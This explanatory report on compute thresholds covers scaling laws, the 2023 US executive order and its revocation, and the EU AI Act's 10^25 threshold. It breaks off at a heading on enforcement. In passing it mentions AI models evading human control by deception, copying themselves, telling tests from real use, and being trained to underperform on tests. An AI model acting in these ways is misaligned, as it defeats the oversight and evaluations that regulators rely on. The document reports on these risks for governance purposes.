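# Why compute-threshold rules for AI were hard to enforce, and the history of software-based AI controls

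## What is training compute, and why did lawmakers choose it as a trigger?

A compute threshold is a legally defined amount of computation. A developer that uses more than that amount to train an AI model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a government, testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft. President Biden set the first such threshold, at 10^26 operations, in an executive order in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets one at 10^25 operations.

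These rules turned out to be hard to enforce for several reasons. A government can announce a rule but never bring it into force, bring it into force but never use it, or try to apply it and find that it has no way to tell who has broken it. These three problems are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

### How developers make a large model

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. To set the weights, an algorithm has the model make predictions about a large body of data, and after each round of mistakes it adjusts the weights so that the next predictions are slightly better. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and their models are called open-weight.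 Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. Pre-training usually uses the most compute. In this stage, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly.

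Distillation, another post-training method, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to improve another of its models, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding the cost of pre-training the second model.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after it has been trained. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model's answers can together take several orders of magnitude more than its training did, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. Extra inference compute can also improve a model's performance. "Reasoning" systems use it to work through intermediate steps before they reply, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from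 post-training and from this extra computation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of possible rules for the inference stage, reports that every existing threshold counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these steps a chip can perform each second. The Institute for Law & AI's article likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

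*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips working for ten weeks. In practice it would take more, because chips in a large cluster never keep up their full rated speed.

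There is less agreement on what to count toward the total than on the unit. Estimates have usually counted only the final pre-training run, but the AI Act's "cumulative" compute also includes fine-tuning and other work.

### Scaling laws

Why would a count of arithmetic steps tell a regulator anything about danger? The argument starts from an empirical regularity. In pre-training, a language model guesses the next fragment of a text over and over, and its loss measures how wrong the guesses are. Researchers found that loss falls in a regular way as developers add compute, along with more data and more weights. They named these regularities scaling laws. The usual form is a power law:

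loss ≈ E + A · C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same fraction, so the improvement depends on how many times compute is multiplied. An extra 10^24 operations therefore helps a small model far more than a very large one, where it makes almost no difference.

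*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower loss. Because of this relationship, a developer that has settled on a design and a budget can estimate, before training starts, how well the base model will predict text. And since the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, the largest runs at any given time also tended to produce the most capable models.

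However, loss is an imperfect guide to capability. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. They may be right, but a regulator will often care about the all-or-nothing question of whether a model can do something dangerous. Risk also depends on more than capability, including who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

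Companies have recently begun to discuss measuring models by loss itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its loss curve. He considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A count of pre-training compute also leaves out that reinforcement learning.

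### The case for compute as a trigger

Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law & AI's article make much the same case, and much of it concerns timing. A law that applies only to finished models cannot make developers protect the weights during training. Developers can know how much compute a run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve and pay for the chips. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins.

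Compute is also a single number that can be compared across different machines, and no similar measure exists for the quality of a dataset or an algorithm. It is hard to game, too. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping its real abilities, but if it cuts the compute and changes nothing else, it gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler concede that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but they class this as natural progress, not circumvention. Even so, a model that stays below the threshold because of better algorithms escapes the duties, whether or not its developer intended that.

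Another attraction of training compute is that outsiders might be able to check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that training takes physical infrastructure and a lot of electricity, that governments can restrict access to the chips, and that engineers can count the operations. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and could in principle use those records to confirm the size of a run without seeing the model's design or its data. The Institute for Law & AI's article cautions that a threshold will be ineffective if regulators cannot tell whether a developer has reached it.

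The last advantage is that compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of 10^26 at about $70 million. These figures are minimums, because they assume cheap chip rental and leave out staff, failed experiments and everything after pre-training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and outsiders estimate that its training took roughly a fifth of 10^26 operations. Most small developers can't afford such sums. But the exemption shrinks over time, because the computation that a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every two years. Unless someone raises the threshold, it will eventually cover smaller firms as well as the very large ones it first applied to.

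### A filter, and what comes after it

Heim and Koessler propose compute as an "initial filter" that picks out a few models for closer study and leaves out the great majority. The Institute for Law & AI's article also describes it as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Neither work proposes using compute to determine whether a model is safe.

The reasoning is that a cruder measure should trigger lighter and more easily reversed duties. A crude measure can justify a duty to notify the authorities or run tests, but not a ban. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as tight security for the model's weights, provided the developer can drop them if tests show the model to be harmless. Other fields already work this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic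 risks of its service, even though crossing that threshold does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

A compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and some of these mistakes are predictable. Specialised models in biology and chemistry need comparatively little compute. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. No threshold for general-purpose models would have caught it. Compute also has no bearing on many ordinary harms, such as copyright infringement or a biased hiring tool, and Heim and Koessler would leave those to laws that apply to models of any size.

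By 2025 the claim had narrowed further. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, still call compute "our best available proxy" before deployment, but say its link to capability has weakened. They would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the day rather than tie it to a fixed level of capability.

Two other kinds of threshold are meant to apply after the initial compute filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a capability threshold as a predefined ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, at which additional safety measures become necessary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with such thresholds by 2024. A risk threshold is a direct limit on expected harm. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed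 one in a billion per flight-hour.

A risk threshold comes closest to what the public cares about, but AI has little accident history for estimating the odds of harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about training and release.

A regulator can ask for a compute figure before training starts. Capability is more closely tied to harm, but testers can't measure it until the developer has trained the model. Even then, they can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. No standard set of tests exists, so a company can choose convenient ones, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

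### Software-based and hardware-based control

A software-based control is a rule or technical limit that acts on code, weights, access or developers' records. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its secure firmware that reports or limits how or where the chip operates.

Compute thresholds belong with software-based controls, even though they measure physical work done by chips, because the chips don't report the count to anyone. The developer calculates the figure from its own logs or design documents and submits it. Ansari, after reviewing the American, European and British approaches, finds that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of confirming that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

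A hardware-enabled mechanism would be closer to a sealed odometer. Nvidia's H100, a later chip than the A100, already has counters that track operations and data traffic. But engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who means to cheat. Tamper-resistant metering on the chip still needs research and development.

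Some controls are both hardware-level and software-based. Ansari's list of 20 "hardware-level" mechanisms includes cloud billing records and know-your-customer rules, which require cloud companies to identify who rents large amounts of computing power. Both concern access to hardware, but they are also software-based controls because they work through accounts and paperwork and don't change the chip.

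## What did the 2023 US executive order require, and what became of it?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction to the federal government, and it can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Most of this order directed agencies to write guidance or carry out studies, but section 4.2 applied directly to AI developers. It required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report information about their largest models, and training compute determined which companies had to report. The full text appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

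### What companies had to report

The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, generally without human labels, had at least tens of billions of weights, and could serve many purposes. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against these uses.

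Nobody can apply a definition like that before testing the model, but the reports were supposed to start at the planning stage. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for who had to report, and to keep them up to date. Until the Secretary set them, interim thresholds applied.

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
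| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Machines in a single data centre, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for AI training |

The order counted integer (whole-number) operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not get under a threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. Biological sequence data are strings of letters that stand for DNA, RNA or proteins.

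The cluster threshold was a speed of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run slower than their peak speed. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and calculated that 10^26 operations would take about 35 million chip-hours. On the same assumptions, a cluster exactly at the threshold would hold 50,000 chips and need about a month. The government could therefore have learned from the cluster reports which sites could produce a reportable model in weeks, regardless of the owners' stated plans.

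Journalists sometimes confused total operations with operations per second. CIO Dive and ABC News's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* both gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the speed at which a computing cluster had to be reported.

For each model, a company had to report its current and planned training, the physical and digital security around that training, who owned and held the weights, and how the weights were protected. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful or unexpected behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or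 virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large clusters had to report only the clusters' existence, location and computing power.

Section 4.2 did not require companies to wait for approval or hold back a model, and it set no consequence for a bad test result. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said at the time that her department would judge whether companies' precautions were sufficient and hold them accountable. But in TIME's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023), Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, said it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a model failed its tests. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block such a model or even order its deletion.

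### Where the numbers came from

Section 4.2 does not explain how any of its figures were derived. The best account of the 10^26 threshold is second-hand. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a White House briefing on the order, told TIME that an official there had said the threshold was meant to exclude current models and probably catch the next generation. CIO Dive quotes a senior official to the same effect. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone had found that danger begins at 10^26.

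In 2023 no publicly known model had crossed the threshold, not even GPT-4, the most capable public model of the time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train AI models was doubling every six months. At that pace, the fivefold gap between GPT-4 and the threshold would close in about 14 months.

At least one model, however, already exceeded the biological threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a 2023 protein model with 100 billion weights, was trained with six times the 10^23 operations that triggered a report. It is less clear how such a model fitted the rest of section 4.2. The interim thresholds covered "any model" above them, but a dual-use foundation model was supposed to have broad training data and many uses, which a protein model lacks.

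Who proposed the numbers became a political question. A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) accused RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the government, of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly section 4. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had said that it helped with the drafting, while a spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Neither account explains why the figure was 10^26 rather than, say, a third of that.

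Critics found the number arbitrary. The investor Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if a model needed 10^26 operations to cure cancer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who borrowed the threshold for a California bill, replied to Horowitz's firm that it was a clear way to exclude models already known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. That is a fairly good argument for using the threshold to exempt existing models, but it doesn't help much with future ones, and both Wiener and the Biden administration treated the figure as temporary. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told TIME that companies anxious about trade secrets might deliberately stay below the threshold by aiming for the same performance with slightly less compute.

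### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to compel the reports. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to steer industry during the Korean War. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other contracts and pay for new production capacity. The president may also require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the Act, including for studies of how well American industry can support the national defence.

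Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its text and history. The information power exists to help administer the Act, which is about securing supplies for national defence, a term it defines to include military and energy production, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. Past presidents mostly used the Act for tangible things. Eisenhower stockpiled minerals, Ford sped up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump ordered companies to make ventilators in the pandemic. Mehra pointed out that AI was not in short supply, and said reports about model tests looked more like preparation for future regulation than help with producing anything.

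Mehra also thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, judges hesitate to read a statute as granting sweeping power over a matter of great economic or political weight unless Congress clearly meant to grant it. Courts have traditionally used the doctrine against agency regulations, so applying it to an executive order would have extended it.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) and explained why the government wanted the information. It argued that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, and that American defence companies will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. The department said the government needed to know who was developing such models and what they could do in order to decide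 whether to encourage more development. It wanted test results because an unreliable model inside a weapon could kill someone by accident, and security details because an enemy could tamper with a model or disable it. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use them.

Mehra's brief understates the strength of this answer. Mehra says the reports served vague aims such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content, but the passages quoted in support come from the order's opening statements of purpose and general policy. Section 4.2 itself ties the reports to the availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Mehra is more convincing in arguing that each demand needs a close link to a defence need. The government can easily show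 that link for the security of a model the armed forces may buy, but less easily for, for example, a commercial chatbot's tendency to copy itself. Still, Mehra accepts that a president could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. Although the word "overreach" suggests a dispute over the government's power to ask questions, the two sides disagreed more about what the questions could cover.

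Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force and Army, called the use of the Act "very aggressive" when the order came out. But he did not expect the companies to sue, since nearly all were already cooperating with the government voluntarily. He thought using the Act to take action against an unsafe model would be a stretch, and more likely to be challenged in court. No court had ruled on either point when the order ended.

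### A survey and two proposed rules

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Section 4.2 therefore took effect, at least for those companies. The Defense Production Act protects their answers as confidential business information.

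Three days later the Bureau published a proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency...* (2024). Its legal authority came instead from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers in a declared national emergency, and from two executive orders. The older order, Order 13984 of January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move on to others. It did not address AI training.

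Under the proposal, American cloud providers would have had to collect each prospective customer's name, address, email, telephone number, source of payment and internet addresses. For foreign customers, they would also have had to verify the identity of the account holder and of anyone who substantially controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it. Providers would have had to require foreign resellers of their services to do the same checks. The Bureau excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries after several commenters objected that including them would exceed the 2021 order.

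Order 14110 added AI training to this scheme. A provider would have had to report to the department when it knew that a foreign customer's purchase could allow the customer to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid this duty by deliberately not looking. The interim test for such a model was narrower than the one for American developers. It covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster that met the cluster threshold, which meant one in a single data centre. A foreign customer that spread a training run over several sites could have fallen outside the test. The department could replace this test with a better one.

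Violations could have brought civil or criminal penalties, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Some commenters on an earlier outline of the identity checks doubted that the checks would work at all, because skilled hackers know how to get past them. Others feared that foreign customers would switch to cloud companies outside the United States.

The second proposal, published on 11 September 2024, would have turned the one-off survey into a quarterly reporting requirement. It covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Those who had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months, would have had to notify the Bureau by email each quarter. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions on the same subjects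 as the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

The Bureau raised the networking speed in its definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would exclude some slower clusters. It also dropped the condition that all the machines sit in a single data centre, so a company could no longer avoid reporting by linking two sites. It specified that a chip's speed be measured without sparsity, a technique for skipping some of the calculations, and that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Chip makers often advertise a peak speed that relies on sparsity, and Clark notes that for the H100 this doubles the figure but generally makes no difference to training. A cluster would reach 10^20 operations a second with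 25,000 chips if the owner used the figure with sparsity, and with 50,000 if the owner used the figure without it.

For models, the Bureau kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and left the biological threshold to a separate survey. It defined training to include fine-tuning as well as pre-training. However, the proposed reporting duty applied to a single training run of more than 10^26 operations, whereas the order had referred to the computing power used to train a model. A developer that reached the total in two separate runs could have argued that it had nothing to report.

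The proposal set no penalties and would have relied on those in the Defense Production Act. Under the Act, wilfully refusing to provide required information is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial next to a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, so any deterrent would have come from the threat of prison and damage to a company's standing with the government.

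The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours, a small burden for companies of this size. Oddly, the range allowed for no covered companies at all, even though the Bureau had sent out a mandatory survey more than seven months earlier. It may have kept the figure vague to protect confidential answers, but it did not explain this in the proposal.

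### The revocation

Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he used Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a list of Biden's orders. The 10^26 threshold had been in force for less than fifteen months.

Neither proposed rule was final when Trump revoked Biden's order, so no one had ever had to comply with either. The revocation ended section 4.2's standing demand for reports from AI developers, on which the reporting rule was based, along with its thresholds. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to survey industry. The cloud rule's duty to report foreign training runs also lost its basis in Biden's order. The revocation did not affect the rule's general identity checks, which came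 from a 2021 order that Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term. Those checks were still only a proposal four years later, so the change of president cannot fully explain the delay. A January 2025 export control on model weights, which also used the 10^26 threshold, rested on separate export law.

The lack of a statute explains much of this outcome. If Congress had written the reporting duty into law, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it. A statute could also have settled what officials may do when a company reports that its model is dangerous. Biden had relied on the Act's power to collect information, and it was doubtful whether the Act would also let him stop a release. Toner said at the time that the order put "the ball in Congress's court", but Congress did not enact the duty before Trump revoked the order.

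The order gave little chance to find out whether the threshold would also have failed technically. As late as September 2024, the Bureau believed that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so there was almost nothing to detect. No public evidence shows a developer hiding a training run or submitting a false figure. The proposed system did have a weakness, because it relied on companies to email the Bureau about their own planned training runs. The Bureau proposed no inspections, although the Defense Production Act already permits inspections of records and premises. Even with inspections, the Bureau would still have needed a reliable way to check a company's compute count.

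Trump's second administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), but by May 2026 the White House was negotiating with the leading AI companies about their fast-improving models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which applies to "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency and other bodies are to identify these models with classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and training compute is not a criterion. Just Security considers this a sound basis for a threshold, because a model either finds and exploits a software flaw or it doesn't. But officials can run such a test only once the model exists.

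The 2026 scheme is also voluntary. Under the order, published in the Federal Register, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Outside this framework, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and suggests that Congress consider whether to legally require testing before release.

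## What does the EU AI Act's threshold do, and who enforces it?

The European Union put its compute threshold in a statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), whereas Biden's reporting duty rested on an executive order that the next president could revoke. The Act applies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though its duties begin in stages. Much of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. The compute threshold is in Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

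The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one, low enough to cover GPT-4 from the start. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest that legislators probably chose it to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones when the Act was drafted.

### A presumption that a developer can contest

Chapter V singles out "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

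Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also add a model by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Compute matters mainly as evidence for the first route. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls this figure an "initial threshold" and compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. The count includes operations used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

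The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 belongs in the systemic-risk category, and a developer who disagrees has to persuade the Commission that it does not. The Act makes no such presumption about models below 10^25, but they can still qualify if tests show high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates them.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know this one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts, which would put the deadline between a week before the start and a week after it. The Commission would then know that a large model was coming, but would have nothing to test. Erben and colleagues accept that such early information may be of limited use for judging risk. They suggest a first notice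 when the developer commits its chips, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final.

Along with its notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require these arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. A developer presumably could not succeed by arguing that it has few customers.

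### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. If the compute figure is unknown, the Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training instead. The criteria also include test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

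Designation is the Act's remedy for models that a compute count misses. A model distilled with little compute that performs like a much larger one could qualify, and so could a small model with a very large number of users. Designation would not cover a narrow drug-discovery tool like MegaSyn, because Chapter V covers only general-purpose models.

A developer must notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, but the Commission has to find a smaller model itself, gather evidence about it and defend its decision to designate it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission may also designate a model that the developer should have reported but didn't.

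Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would let outsiders check whether an obvious candidate was missing.

### What developers have to do

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models of any size. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

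Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Crossing the threshold also affects an exemption for developers of open-weight models. The Act exempts many of them from keeping technical documentation and informing companies that build on the model, but only if the model has no systemic risk.

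These duties go further than Biden's order, which did not require companies to reduce the risks they found in testing. However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to start training or to release a model.

### The July 2025 guidelines

Article 53 depends on the term "general-purpose", which is hard to define. The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the term. They do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

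The guidelines introduced a second, lower compute figure. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes about 10^23 operations. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, that would cost roughly $70,000, which many small companies could afford.

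The 10^23 figure is only indicative. A model above it is not general-purpose if it does a single job, such as transcribing speech, and a sufficiently versatile model below it may be general-purpose. Developers also can't avoid the rules by releasing only a smaller version of a model. According to Technology's Legal Edge, that version still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from met the test.

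Many companies modify someone else's model instead of training their own from scratch. If every such company became a provider, a small firm that fine-tuned an open-weight model on its customer emails would have to produce the same paperwork as the original developer. The Commission therefore set another compute test, under which a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

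If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. When the original doesn't have systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only what it changed. When the original does and the modification's compute exceeds the threshold, the modifier becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

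This test protects small firms well, but it is a poor measure of danger. A third of 10^25 operations would cost more than $2 million at the same prices, while DeepSeek's distillation reportedly cost about $10,000. Someone could add a harmful ability to an open-weight model, or remove its safeguards, and stay far below a third. A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's collection proposes judging modified models by how their behaviour has changed. That approach could catch cheap but dangerous changes, though it would require testing, which the compute test avoids.

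### The proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without legislators passing a new law. Under Article 51(3), it must do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

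In 2025 Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26. They argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including some from the previous generation that probably posed no systemic risk. A higher threshold, they said, would leave the authorities with few enough models to evaluate thoroughly.

They also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year, because the right figure could change in either direction. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators might also have reason to raise it, because society may learn to live with a once dangerous capability and they can evaluate only so many models. At each review, the authorities would look at how many models the threshold captured, how much recent models had improved and how far algorithms had advanced. As another option, the experts suggested tying the threshold to the frontier, for example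 by keeping it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

Whether the advice is right depends on the threshold's purpose, which the experts left open. The threshold should rise as training runs grow if it is meant to show regulators what is coming next, but fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to catch every model with a given level of capability. The Act's wording favours the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Under that definition, a model can drop out of the frontier as newer models overtake it, even if its own capabilities stay the same.

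The capacity argument for raising the threshold is weaker than it looks. A higher threshold would spare the Commission many notifications, but it would also remove the presumption for models between 10^25 and 10^26. If one of those models were dangerous, the Commission might have to discover it and build the case for designation itself. Erben and colleagues cite designation as a reason the threshold doesn't need to be perfect, but designation also takes staff.

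So far the Commission has kept the original threshold. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which the Council of the European Union presents as targeted changes to solve implementation problems. The Commission's online edition of the Act, which marks these changes, showed none in Article 51 as of 27 July 2026, and the threshold was still 10^25. The experts' study states that its recommendations are not the Commission's position.

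### The code of practice

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

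The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's Commitment 8, which requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance. The company must describe this division in its written safety framework and give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

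Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that refuses still has the same legal duties. Under Article 55(2), a company can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A company that follows neither the code nor such a standard must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

Most large Western developers signed the code in summer 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Meta announced that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

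Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions more than 180 signatories, but they signed a later code on labelling AI-generated content, not this one.

### Who enforces the rules, and from when

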